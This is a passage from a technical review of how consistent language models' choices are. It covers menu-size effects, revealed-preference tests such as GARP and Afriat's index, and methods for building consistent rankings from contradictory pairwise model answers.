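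Jev's reported probabilities shift more as the menu grows. When Rajput and colleagues added unrelated labels to the list, the typical shift rose from 0.26 with four options to 0.53 with 16, 0.83 with 64 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1 could turn a reported probability of 0.70 into anything from 0.46 to 0.86. Accuracy fell only from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent, so the extra labels affected the probabilities much more than the answers. When the extra labels came from the same field as the message, the shift at 255 options was smaller, at 0.80, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. A company that acts automatically whenever Jev reports more than 70 per cent would need to reset that threshold every time it lengthened the list.

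One remedy is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each label and compare the probabilities of "yes". With this method, adding options moved the ratios by less than 0.02. But choosing the label with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing the whole list, and the gap was nearly 16 points at 128 options. Presenting all the labels together evidently helps Jev distinguish similar ones.

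Two small open models had the smallest and largest shifts in odds. Kev-4B, which scores each option without seeing the others, shifted by no more than 0.03. A base version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, which reads the whole list as part of its prompt, shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. But Kev-4B's stable odds made it less accurate on long lists, because every added label took a share of the probability. On the harder messages, its accuracy fell from 75 per cent with two options to 58 per cent with 255, most of them unrelated. Jev's fell from 73 to 63 per cent. If the user wants the best pick from a long list, fixed odds are the wrong target, though α remains a reasonable one.

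### From pairs to long menus

A developer who has tested only pairs needs to know whether an option that wins in pairs will also win on the full menu. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) tested this on Laya, an open model that does the same kind of job as Jev. The paper used nested menus, in which each longer list contains all the shorter ones, and also compared the correct label with each rival separately.

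Laya's odds of choosing the right label over a given rival changed with the size of the menu. The gap between their raw scores grew by 0.24 to 2.07 each time the number of options doubled. In one version the gap was already 26, so an increase of 2 made no practical difference to its answers. Accordingly, the share of menus on which the right label beat every rival in pairwise comparisons was within 4.7 percentage points of Laya's accuracy on the full menu.

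Despite that close match, the two results differ on many individual menus. Khan and colleagues report that, on menus of 24, the released version of Laya picked the right label 67.6 per cent of the time and chose it in every pair 65.4 per cent of the time, and that the two results agreed on 78 per cent of menus. So on about 12 per cent of menus, Laya picked the right label from all 24 but chose another label over it in at least one pair, which violates α. On about 10 per cent, it chose the right label in every pair but not from the full menu, which violates γ. The two kinds of failure nearly cancel in the averages. Each menu appeared in a single random order, so position effects probably explain some of the failures.

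When Laya picked the right label from a menu of 24, that label lost at least one of its 23 pairwise comparisons in about 18 per cent of cases. If the pairwise choices were random, a label would almost certainly lose at least one. Laya's pairwise choices are therefore a useful guide to its choices from long menus, but a developer who needs the two to agree should test the long menus directly.

### Decoys and compromises

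Sellers would like to know whether they can steer a purchasing agent by adding a product that nobody is meant to buy. In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes the option that beats it more likely to be chosen. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) also describes a phantom version in people, which occurs even when the inferior option is visible but unavailable.

The phantom effect, in which mentioning an unavailable option influences the choice, complicates the test with the locked-away snow chains. Mentioning the chains in both prompts keeps the evidence about the weather constant, but it may also influence the choice in both. Measuring that influence requires a third prompt that doesn't mention the chains.

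Rajput and colleagues looked for an attraction effect in Jev by adding a label similar to the wrong answer. The new label lowered the wrong answer's probability instead of raising it, and shifted the odds towards the right answer by 0.10. This is weak evidence about shopping, because a similar label is not clearly inferior in the way that a worse and more expensive product is. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio is clearly inferior to both of the others, so it gives neither an advantage. A proper test needs a decoy that is worse than one option but not worse than the other.

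The evidence is better for the *compromise effect*, in which adding an extreme option moves the choice towards the middle. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, from the documentation of PrefGraph, a software library for analysing choices, reports an experiment with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The experiment used five office tasks, such as screening job applicants or approving purchases, each with five possible actions. For each of 50 cases and five system prompts, the model chose from each of the ten pairs of actions and from five of the triples.

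In one case, an applicant had experience with data pipelines but no degree in computer science. Offered "hold" or "phone screen", GPT-4o mini chose "phone screen". With "reject" also available, it chose "hold", which was now the middle option. Extra options don't always move choices towards the middle, however. In content moderation, adding the lenient option "approve" moved one choice from removing a post to suspending its author.

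At temperature 0, between 74 and 92 per cent of the combinations of case and prompt were free of contradictions, depending on the task. A random chooser would avoid contradictions only about once in 2,000 tries, because its ten pairwise choices form a strict ranking 12 per cent of the time and its five picks from triples would then all have to match that ranking. PrefGraph reports 37 reversals between two old options across 1,250 triples, or about 3 per cent. The rate is somewhat higher if we leave out combinations with too few usable answers. Fifteen of the reversals came from job screening.

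Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these reversals, because only 8 to 12 per cent of menus produced more than one answer across 20 repeats at temperature 0.7. Some of the contradictions were recorded because, when a post was severe and the menu contained only mild actions, GPT-4o mini sometimes named a severe action that was not on the menu. PrefGraph's test counts this as inconsistent, although a model that never goes below a certain penalty may be following its ranking faithfully.

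Several differences could explain why these rates are low and Upadhyay's are high. The menus in PrefGraph's experiment had at most three options, the actions mostly ran from mild to severe, and GPT-4o mini is probably stronger than the four film recommenders. Films that suit the same viewer are also more likely than these actions to be nearly tied. Testing one model on both tasks with menus of the same size would separate these explanations.

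### Reasoning models and the models of late 2026

Each test of the newest models covers only part of the question. Chang, Saito and Zhu varied the menu of watches they offered GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but they measured how far the models' choices were from random utility. That distance cannot be converted into the share of choices that change when one watch is removed.

Song and colleagues covered more models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but every request contained the full menu. Their results still suggest where α violations would be likely. Reversing the options changed 170 of GPT-6.1-sol's 1,700 answers but raised the number of correct answers by only six. Of the 487 questions that all the language models and both versions of Jev initially answered correctly, GPT-6.1-sol answered 98 per cent correctly in all eight orders. Its answers were unstable mostly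 on questions that were difficult for it, much as Buchanan and Foster's models were unstable on portfolios of nearly equal value.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests reasoning models against axioms of rational choice, including the independence axiom from the theory of gambles, under which a preference between two lotteries should depend only on the parts where they differ. The test compares pairs of lotteries and never adds an option to the menu, so a reasoning model could pass it and still stop choosing an item when a different item is removed from the menu.

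## Measuring how far choices are from consistent: pairs, budgets and prices

Most models will make at least one circular set of choices if asked enough questions, so a developer needs to know how inconsistent the answers are. We can only count the contradictions when a model picks named objects from menus, but when it spends a budget at known prices, we can also calculate how much money each contradiction involves.

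Suppose a purchasing agent buys coffee and tea for an office. In week 1, coffee costs $1 a packet and tea $2, and the agent spends $20 on 4 packets of coffee and 8 of tea. In week 2, coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and the agent spends $20 on 9 packets of coffee and 2 of tea. In week 3, coffee costs $3 and tea $2, and the agent spends $30 on 6 packets of each. The table shows what every basket costs at each week's prices, with the agent's actual spending in bold.

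| | Basket 1 (4 coffee, 8 tea) | Basket 2 (9 coffee, 2 tea) | Basket 3 (6 coffee, 6 tea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 prices | **$20** | $13 | $18 |
| Week 2 prices | $16 | **$20** | $18 |
| Week 3 prices | $28 | $31 | **$30** |

In week 1 the agent bought basket 1 when basket 2 would have cost only $13. In week 2 it bought basket 2 when basket 1 would have cost $16. If the office always prefers more coffee and tea to less, no ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

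Buying a basket *reveals a preference* for it over any basket that cost no more, and a strict preference over any that cost less. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) applies Richter's condition to these preferences, so no loop of them may contain a strict one.

### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that GARP is exactly the right condition for choices from budgets. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a modern statement, in which these three claims are equivalent:

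- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them, meaning that each purchase has the highest utility the budget allowed.
- There are numbers U and λ for each week, with every λ positive, such that for any two weeks s and t

U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − spending in week t).

Here U_t is the utility of basket t, and λ_t is roughly what an extra dollar was worth that week. For weeks 1 and 2, the inequalities are

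U₂ ≤ U₁ − 7λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 4λ₂.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −7λ₁ − 4λ₂, which is impossible. Weeks 2 and 3 on their own cause no trouble, because U₂ = 2, U₃ = 0, λ₂ = 1 and λ₃ = 2 satisfy both inequalities. These numbers also give us a utility function for c packets of coffee and t of tea:

U(c, t) = the smaller of 2c + t − 18 and 6c + 4t − 60.

An agent that maximised this function could have made both purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that agents with many other utility functions could have made them too. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of what the agent would buy at very different prices.

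### Four ways to measure the departure

The simplest measure is the number of loops. The three weeks contain three loops: one between weeks 1 and 2, one between weeks 1 and 3, and one that runs from week 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1.

Houtman and Maks proposed counting the fewest observations we would have to delete to make the rest consistent. Here that number is one, because all three loops pass through week 1. This measure is good at spotting a few inconsistent answers in an otherwise consistent record, but it can be slow to compute. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on large data sets.

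*Afriat's efficiency index*, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, measures how far the comparison must be relaxed before the loops disappear. We count a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest e, up to 1, at which GARP holds (strictly, the limit of such values). In week 2, basket 1 cost 80 per cent of what the agent spent, so the loop between weeks 1 and 2 breaks once e falls below 0.80. The other two loops break earlier, at 0.93, so the index is 0.80. Some utility function then ranks each purchase above every basket that was more than 20 per cent cheaper.

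The *money-pump index* measures what a dealer could earn from a loop, as a share of the agent's spending. In the loop between weeks 1 and 2, the dealer buys basket 2 for $13 at week 1's prices and sells it to the agent for $20 at week 2's prices. The dealer then buys basket 1 for $16 at week 2's prices and sells it to the agent for $20 at week 1's prices. The profit is $11 on $40 of spending, or 27.5 per cent. The index is 8 per cent for the loop between weeks 1 and 3 and 15.7 per cent for the three-week loop.

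| Measure | Weeks 1 and 2 | All three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loops | 1 | 3 |
| Purchases to delete | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Afriat's index | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Money-pump index, averaged over loops | 27.5% | 17.1% |

Adding week 3 makes the record look worse by the number of loops, the same by Afriat's index, and better by the other two measures. The new loops are milder than the old one, so they lower the average. Afriat's index doesn't change because it depends only on the loop that is hardest to break.

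Afriat's index can also miss a violation. Suppose the agent had only $16 in week 2 and bought 7 coffee and 2 tea. Basket 1 would also have cost exactly $16, so the purchase still reveals a weak preference for the new basket over basket 1. In week 1 the new basket would have cost $11, less than the agent spent, so the two choices violate GARP. But any e below 1 makes basket 1 unaffordable in week 2 and breaks the loop, so the index is 1, the score of a perfectly consistent chooser. The money-pump index for the same choices is 25 per cent. Andrews proves that exact ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent always spends its whole budget.

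The money-pump index has the opposite weakness. If the agent had bought slightly more coffee and less tea in week 1, basket 1 would have cost just over $16 in week 2. That small change would remove the loop and drop the index from 25 per cent to zero.

### When random choices would pass

A good score means little if random choices would usually get one too. Suppose that in weeks 1 and 2 the agent had spent its $20 by picking a random point on each week's budget line. A third of the points on week 1's line cost less than $20 at week 2's prices, and a third of those on week 2's line cost less than $20 at week 1's. The choices violate GARP only if both purchases fall in those thirds, which happens one time in nine, so a random agent would pass 89 per cent of the time.

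The test gets harder to pass with more budgets but easier with more goods. In Crawford and Tian's example with two budgets, random choices pass about 82 per cent of the time with two goods and 95 per cent with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of budgets and under mild conditions on prices, the share of random choices that pass approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

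This is because every loop needs at least one basket that was affordable at another week's prices, even though those prices were higher on average relative to the budget. Such a basket has to lean heavily towards goods that were cheap in that other week. Random spending over many goods rarely produces such a basket.

In simulations with prices as varied as those that Denver households paid for groceries in the 1990s, random choices from ten budgets pass the consistency test more than 90 per cent of the time once there are nine goods. With fifty budgets and 20 goods, they pass 95 per cent of the time. A tester can recover some of the test's power by assuming that preferences within each group of goods don't depend on the other groups. With 24 goods and ten budgets, nearly every random chooser passes the ordinary test, but at most 7 per cent pass if the choices within each group of four goods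 must also be consistent. The assumption has to be reasonable, though, and it may fail if milk and coffee are in different groups, because an office's taste for milk may well depend on how much coffee it buys.

### GPT-3.5 on a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of Afriat's index on a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, to divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 pairs of prices. The goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each of the four versions 100 times and also tested 347 people.

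| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choice from 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The test had enough power, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But the random choosers' average index was about 0.72, judging by the margins that Chen and colleagues report, so a score of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues also reworded the prices from "1 point buys so many units" to "so many points buy 1 unit", which leaves every budget unchanged. The rewording reduced GPT-3.5's score on sharing money with a stranger to about the level of random choice. People's scores fell too, but much less.

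Even the near-perfect scores may reflect one simple rule instead of four sets of preferences. Chen and colleagues estimated a utility function for each version, and for GPT-3.5 all four are close to that of a chooser that divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys 0.8 kilograms of meat or 0.2 of tomatoes, this chooser spends 80 points on meat and 20 on tomatoes, and it does the same when the goods are dollars today and dollars next month. The rule maximises a utility function (the sum of the square roots of the two quantities), so its choices satisfy GARP. The estimates for people varied much more between versions.

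The experiment used only two goods. In that setting, choices that satisfy the weak axiom cannot form longer loops, so the experiment could not detect a model whose choices are consistent across every pair of purchases but inconsistent across three or more. Andrews suggests testing models in richer settings, since their answers are inexpensive to collect. Crawford and Tian's result means that a tester who adds goods should also add many more budgets.

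Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a female, elderly or college-educated decision maker made no difference to its scores. Professional roles may matter more. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models' choices considerably less consistent with GARP. A company that gives its purchasing agent a job title should therefore include that title in the prompt when it runs the test.

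### Moral trade-offs

Seror applied the method to moral questions. In October 2024 he asked 39 models to rate from 0 to 5 their agreement with five statements, one of which was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 listed sets of answers, all on the same "budget". Moving one answer in a given direction meant compromising on others, at a rate that varied from round to round.

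A list of 100 random options may leave out the answers a model would rank highest, which could force even a consistent chooser to violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's Afriat index with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. By this measure, two models were more consistent than at least 99 per cent of the simulated choosers, seven were more consistent than at least 95 per cent, and nine were more consistent than at least 90 per cent.

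Thirty of the 39 models were not clearly better than random. About two of 39 random choosers would reach the 95 per cent mark by luck, so the seven models that reached it are more than chance would produce, though one or two of them may have been lucky. Seror emphasises that every provider had at least one model among the seven. The low scores do not prove that the other models had unstable moral views, because some models chose "Option 1" throughout, and one reply described the choice as random. Reading 100 rows of five numbers was probably hard for models of that period.

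### Scale and reasoning

Models appear much more consistent when asked simple pairwise questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness. They asked most questions ten times in each order and pooled the answers. The share of triples that formed a cycle was lower for more capable models, and was below 1 per cent for the largest, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

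That is a small departure from a ranking, but 500 outcomes make 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 207,000 cycles. Part of the consistency comes from the design, because pooling both orders of the options cancels much of the position effect. A user who asks only once would still encounter that effect. On a sample of close comparisons, GPT-4o leaned towards the option labelled A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. Many of the outcomes are also far apart in value, which makes them easier to rank.

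Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the rankings predict models' answers to open-ended questions. They asked, for example, which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the one its pairwise answers ranked highest. The largest models did so a little over 60 per cent of the time. Andrews adds that Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later stress-tested models' preferences and found substantial incoherence, so he considers the strength of the original finding contested.

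Reasoning before answering seems to make models' choices more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* tests models on four axioms that together guarantee that a chooser maximises expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence, and continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly. Across several model families, models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often. The paper concludes that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. This is too sweeping, because Buchanan and Foster's models rarely violated transitivity without reasoning.

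The same paper shows that a consistency score is a poor measure of how good the choices are. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B accepted a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout exceeded the guaranteed alternative. When the prompt told it to act afraid, it refused almost every gamble, however favourable. Its consistency score fell only slightly, because a utility function can easily describe someone who always refuses to gamble.

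### Consistency as a training signal

Andrews cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who showed that a dealer can run money pumps on language models with circular preferences. Models with inconsistent probabilities are also open to *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and of no rain at 50 per cent, a bookmaker can sell it two bets for $1.10 in total, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and will pay out exactly $1. Chadwick and colleagues proposed correcting the model's answers afterwards, but Andrews would rather use the inconsistencies in training.

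He proposes that a developer generate artificial choice problems, record the model's answers, and compute a penalty that is zero when the answers are consistent. For budgets, the penalty is 1 minus Afriat's index, so the agent that bought coffee and tea would incur a penalty of 0.20. For probabilities, it is the bookmaker's guaranteed profit per dollar staked. A third penalty tests whether a model's investments fit a single set of beliefs together with a single utility function. The penalties depend only on how consistent the model's answers are with one another, so no human has to label the right answers.

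The case for using these penalties instead of an assortment of consistency checks rests on theorems like Afriat's. A model's purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they maximise some utility function, so if they pass, no further test of the same purchases can show otherwise. Afriat's index also changes gradually as the purchases change, which makes it better suited to training than the money-pump index, which can jump suddenly. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways and penalising contradictions between the versions, which would target the weakness that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. He would keep the model in one role for each batch of questions, since an economist and a grocery shopper may have different preferences.

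The penalty does not distinguish a good utility function from a bad one, and Andrews says that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. For example, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's pairwise answers and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Making those answers more consistent would only entrench that valuation. A model could also avoid the penalty without learning anything about its user. A purchasing agent that always spends half the budget on coffee and half on tea satisfies GARP, even in an office where nobody drinks tea. Andrews therefore proposes the penalties to supplement human feedback and other training signals.

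Consistency may still be a useful sign that a model has understood a user. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bonin, Heuillet and Durand, 2025) tests whether small open models can tell from a user's recent history which of two lists of items that user would prefer. When the lists contained different films or products, models with more transitive answers tended to lose less of the user's rating by choosing the wrong list. On films, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.79 for transitivity and lost 0.05 on average, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.44 and lost 0.32. But Qwen2.5-7B also lost only 0.05, with a transitivity of 0.57. When the two lists held the same songs or news articles in a different order, the models did little better than chance on either measure, and consistency did not indicate which model to trust.

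## Building a consistent choice function from inconsistent answers

A developer can get consistent choices from a model whose answers contradict each other by using ordinary code to turn those answers into a ranking and choose from it. Karnysheva and colleagues compared five procedures for their car assistant.

In *Pointwise*, the model scores each object's relevance to the context separately, using a whole number between stated limits, and the system chooses the highest scorer on the menu. Some objects must tie if there are fewer possible scores than objects. In *Listwise*, a single prompt lists all the objects and requests a ranking without ties. In *Pairwise-Test*, the model chooses the more relevant of two objects and may not reply "none". The system uses these answers unchanged, so they can form a cycle. *Pairwise-Score* and *Pairwise-SCC* also compare pairs, but they resolve inconsistencies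 in the answers before choosing.

The repairs build on a method for ordering search results. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because the alternatives worked badly. Scores from separate calls are comparable only if the model uses the scale in the same way every time. When asked for a ranked list instead, models often omitted or repeated items. FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, often named a single document or put the documents in numerical order.

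Newer models handle lists much better. In *BlitzRank*, Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash order the top 100 documents for each of many searches. Ranking 20 documents at a time, in overlapping groups, scored 56.7 on a 100-point measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. Comparing documents in pairs scored 57.0 but used six times as many tokens. Pairs still have one advantage for a choice function, because they can reveal ties.

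### The queried preference

The *queried preference*, written ≿_Q, is the relation that Karnysheva and colleagues take directly from the model's replies when it is asked about each pair in both orders, before they repair any inconsistencies.

| One order | Other order | Queried preference |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | x ≻ y |
| x | y | tie |
| x | "none" | tie |
| "none" | "none" | tie |
| x | invalid | x ≻ y |
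| invalid | invalid | no relation |

A single "none" therefore turns a clear answer into a tie. If one reply is invalid, however, the other alone decides the pair, so a position effect can be mistaken for a strict preference.

### Two repairs of the same answers

Suppose a model compares every pair of the five objects from the rain example, with each pair presented in both orders. It prefers the raincoat to the umbrella both times. It also consistently ranks the umbrella first among the other four objects, followed by the jacket, the laptop and the keys. But when it compares the raincoat with the jacket, the laptop or the keys, its answer depends on which object comes first, so those three pairs are ties.

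Pairwise-Score gives an option one point for each option it beats and half a point for each tie:

score(x) = (number of y with x ≻_Q y) + ½ × (number of y with x ~_Q y)

The system then returns the highest scorers on the menu.

| Object | Wins | Ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| raincoat | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| jacket | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| laptop | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| keys | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

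If only the umbrella and the raincoat are available, the system recommends the umbrella, although the model chose the raincoat both times it compared the two. This can be an improvement because each score pools four comparisons, which reduces the influence of any one mistaken answer. But if the model was right about the raincoat and wrong about the keys, the repair has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

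Pairwise-SCC builds a graph with an arrow from x to y whenever x ≿_Q y, so a tie gets an arrow in each direction. It then merges any two options if a chain of arrows leads from each to the other. The resulting groups are called strongly connected components (SCCs). In the example, arrows lead from the raincoat to the umbrella, then to the jacket, the laptop and the keys, and the tie between the keys and the raincoat leads back to the start. All five objects end up in one class, so the method ranks the keys equal to the umbrella for use in the rain.

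Now suppose that a better prompt removes two of the ties, so that the model prefers the raincoat to the jacket and the laptop in both orders. The scores become 3.5 for the raincoat, 3 for the umbrella, 2 for the jacket, 1 for the laptop and 0.5 for the keys, and this ranking agrees with every strict answer the model gave. Pairwise-SCC still merges all five objects, because the one remaining tie, between the highest-scoring raincoat and the lowest-scoring keys, closes a loop through the other three.

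The procedure for finding a ranking behind recorded choices also merged options joined by a loop. This was safe because the procedure applied only when no loop contained a strict step. Pairwise-SCC merges options even when their loop contains a strict step, so it can discard clear answers.

Pairwise-Score has the opposite fault, since it creates distinctions the user doesn't make. With 40 objects, scores run from 0 to 39 in half points, and two objects tie only if their results against all the others add up to the same total. A single stray "none" can give an umbrella and an equally good raincoat different scores.

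The car experiment shows both faults. The user whose preferences Karnysheva and colleagues took as the standard had an average of 3.56 indifference classes per context. With GPT-4's answers, Pairwise-Score produced 24.5 classes and Pairwise-SCC produced 2.04, while Pointwise came closest to the user's number with 4.00. With Llama 2's answers, Pairwise-SCC produced 1.04, so it tied all 40 objects in nearly every context. Pairwise-SCC therefore did very badly on a measure that counts only strict preferences, though it did best on one that also counts ties.

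### Why more options make merging worse

Suppose the best option has a 5 per cent chance of failing to win any given comparison. It wins all four of its comparisons 81 per cent of the time when there are five options, but wins all 39 only 14 per cent of the time when there are 40. One failure is enough to merge it with other options.

*Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (Saile and Suksompong, 2018) proves a general version for comparisons without ties. Suppose each comparison is independent and each side wins with probability at least p. If p shrinks more slowly than 1/n as the number of options n grows, the probability that the top class contains every option approaches 1. Allowing ties only adds arrows, so it can't prevent the options from merging into one class.

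The theorem's assumption is too pessimistic for a good model, which will almost never prefer the keys to the umbrella when it is raining. If the model only makes errors between options of similar value, the merged classes stay small. But order effects can produce many of the ties that cause mergers. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ten language models contradict themselves. Gemma 2 (9B) gave the same answer in both orders for 78 per cent of pairs of text summaries, the highest share among the models that answered directly. The other 22 per cent would be ties in the queried preference. At that rate, 40 objects would produce about 170 ties.

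BlitzRank merges loops in the same way, with much better results. When GPT-4.1 ranked ten documents at a time, BlitzRank grouped 100 documents into about 94 classes. Documents within a merged class tended to be similar, and the spread of their scores on a standard keyword-matching measure was about 40 per cent smaller than among neighbouring documents that had not merged.

However, these figures do not show that Pairwise-SCC would now work well in the car. BlitzRank asks for strict rankings of small groups, so no single reply can contain a tie. It also stops once it has settled the top ten, leaving many pairs uncompared. Agrawal and colleagues warn that one wrong answer could in principle collapse a long chain into a single class, though they think this is rare with capable models.

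### Ranking once or ranking every menu

Both repairs guarantee α and β if the system ranks all the options once, stores the ranking and uses it for every menu. We only need to show that each method produces a weak order, and scores always produce one.

For Pairwise-SCC, assume that the queried preference is complete and take two different classes, C and D. Every member of C has an arrow to or from every member of D, and these arrows all point the same way, since arrows in both directions would have merged C and D. A loop among classes would also have merged them, so the classes can be ranked from best to worst. The system returns the options on the menu that belong to the highest class represented there. If the model gives two invalid replies about a pair, this argument can fail, and the system may have nothing to return when those two options are the only ones available.

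The guarantee also fails if the system repeats the repair for each menu. Suppose the model prefers the umbrella to the raincoat, the raincoat to the jacket, and the jacket to the umbrella, regardless of the order in which each pair is presented. On the full menu, Pairwise-SCC merges all three into one class and returns them. If the jacket is unavailable and the system repeats the repair, it finds no loop and returns only the umbrella. Removing the jacket has caused it to drop the raincoat, which violates α. With stored classes, it would have returned both the umbrella and the raincoat.

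Only α fails in this way. On any menu, the recomputed method returns the options from which a chain of arrows leads to every other option on that menu. A chain on a small menu still exists when the menu grows, so β and γ hold. Removing unchosen options also leaves the method's choice unchanged, a condition that *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* discusses. A tester who removes only unchosen options will therefore never notice the violation of α.

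Recomputing Pairwise-Score for each menu can violate α even when the strict answers contain no cycle. In the example with five rain objects and three ties, Pairwise-Score chooses the umbrella from the full menu. When only the umbrella and the raincoat remain, their new scores depend only on the direct comparison between them, and it chooses the raincoat.

Voting theory has the same problem. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) shows this with Condorcet's paradox, where a method that treats all voters and all candidates alike has to declare a three-way tie. If one candidate then withdraws, one of the two remaining winners loses under majority rule. The same argument applies to any repair that treats all options alike and follows the model's direct answer when only two are available. When the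 model's answers form a cycle, the developer has to give up either α or some of those direct answers.

The 40 objects in the car are known in advance, so ranking them once is easy, but a purchasing agent finds new products in every search. If it adds a new product to a stored ranking under Pairwise-Score, the points from the new comparisons can reverse the order of two old products. Under Pairwise-SCC, a new product can merge old classes but never reverse their order, because the old arrows remain in place. An agent that keeps adding products under Pairwise-SCC therefore gradually loses distinctions between products.

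### Calls and shortcuts

Asking about all 780 pairs of car objects in both orders takes 1,560 calls per context.

| Procedure | Calls for 40 objects | Can return ties | α and β guaranteed if stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 40 | yes | yes |
| Listwise | 1 | no | yes, if the list is complete |
| Pairwise-Test | up to 1,560 | yes | no |
| Pairwise-Score | 1,560 | yes | yes |
| Pairwise-SCC | 1,560 | yes | yes, if no pair lacks a relation |

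The full car experiment, with 23 contexts, needs 35,880 calls for each model and prompt template. At one call per second, this would take about ten hours, but the calls are independent, so a developer can send them in parallel.

Qin and colleagues also tried two methods that need fewer model calls. One uses the model's answers inside heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm. The other starts from an existing ranking and moves up the list from the bottom, swapping neighbours when the model disagrees with their order. Ten passes over 40 objects need at most 390 comparisons, or 780 calls. On two sets of searches, with 100 passages per search, FLAN-UL2 scored 72.4 and 70.7 with all pairs, 72.7 and 70.5 with ten passes, and 71.9 and 69.4 with heapsort, on the same 100-point measure as above.

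These scores depend only on the first ten results, which is reasonable for a search engine. A choice function must also order the lowest-ranked options correctly, because sometimes they are the only ones available. Ten passes bring the best objects to the top but may leave the jacket, the laptop and the keys roughly where the initial ranking put them. The stored ranking still satisfies α and β, but where it places those three objects may depend more on the initial ranking than on the model's answers.

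BlitzRank makes fewer model calls by inferring some comparisons. If the model ranks x above y and y above z, BlitzRank places x above z without asking. With ten documents per prompt, this gave nearly the same quality as pairwise comparison (56.9 against 57.0) using about an eighth of the tokens. But the inference assumes transitivity, and a skipped comparison might have revealed a cycle, so a developer who wants to measure the model's consistency cannot use this shortcut.

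### Training the model to be consistent

A developer can also try to reduce the model's contradictions at their source, the training data. Liu and colleagues propose a method for this called REPAIR, which uses a win count like that of Pairwise-Score. They took human judgements about which of two summaries is better and reversed 10 per cent of them to simulate noise. They then ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. From this ranking they generated a new set of comparisons, which therefore contained no contradictions, and trained Llama 3 (8B) on it.

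| Training data | Sets of five without a cycle | Same answer in both orders | Opposite answer to "which is worse?" | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| repaired comparisons | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| repaired, plus "worse" questions | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 69.7% |

Training on comparisons produced most of the improvement, even when the comparisons contradicted each other. Repairing the data raised the share of sets without a cycle by another 3.5 points but barely changed agreement with people. The model learned to handle "which is worse?" only when the training data included that question.

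The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. In a second set of results, the model trained on noisy data gave the same answer in both orders only 79.6 per cent of the time. This is nearly nine points less than in the table, a larger gap than the 2.8-point difference shown there for the repair. For the second set, Liu and colleagues also cut the repaired data to the size of the noisy data. The share of sets without a cycle still rose from 92.4 to 96.3 per cent, so the benefit does not come only from having more examples. Agreement with people fell from 71.3 to 69.1 per cent.

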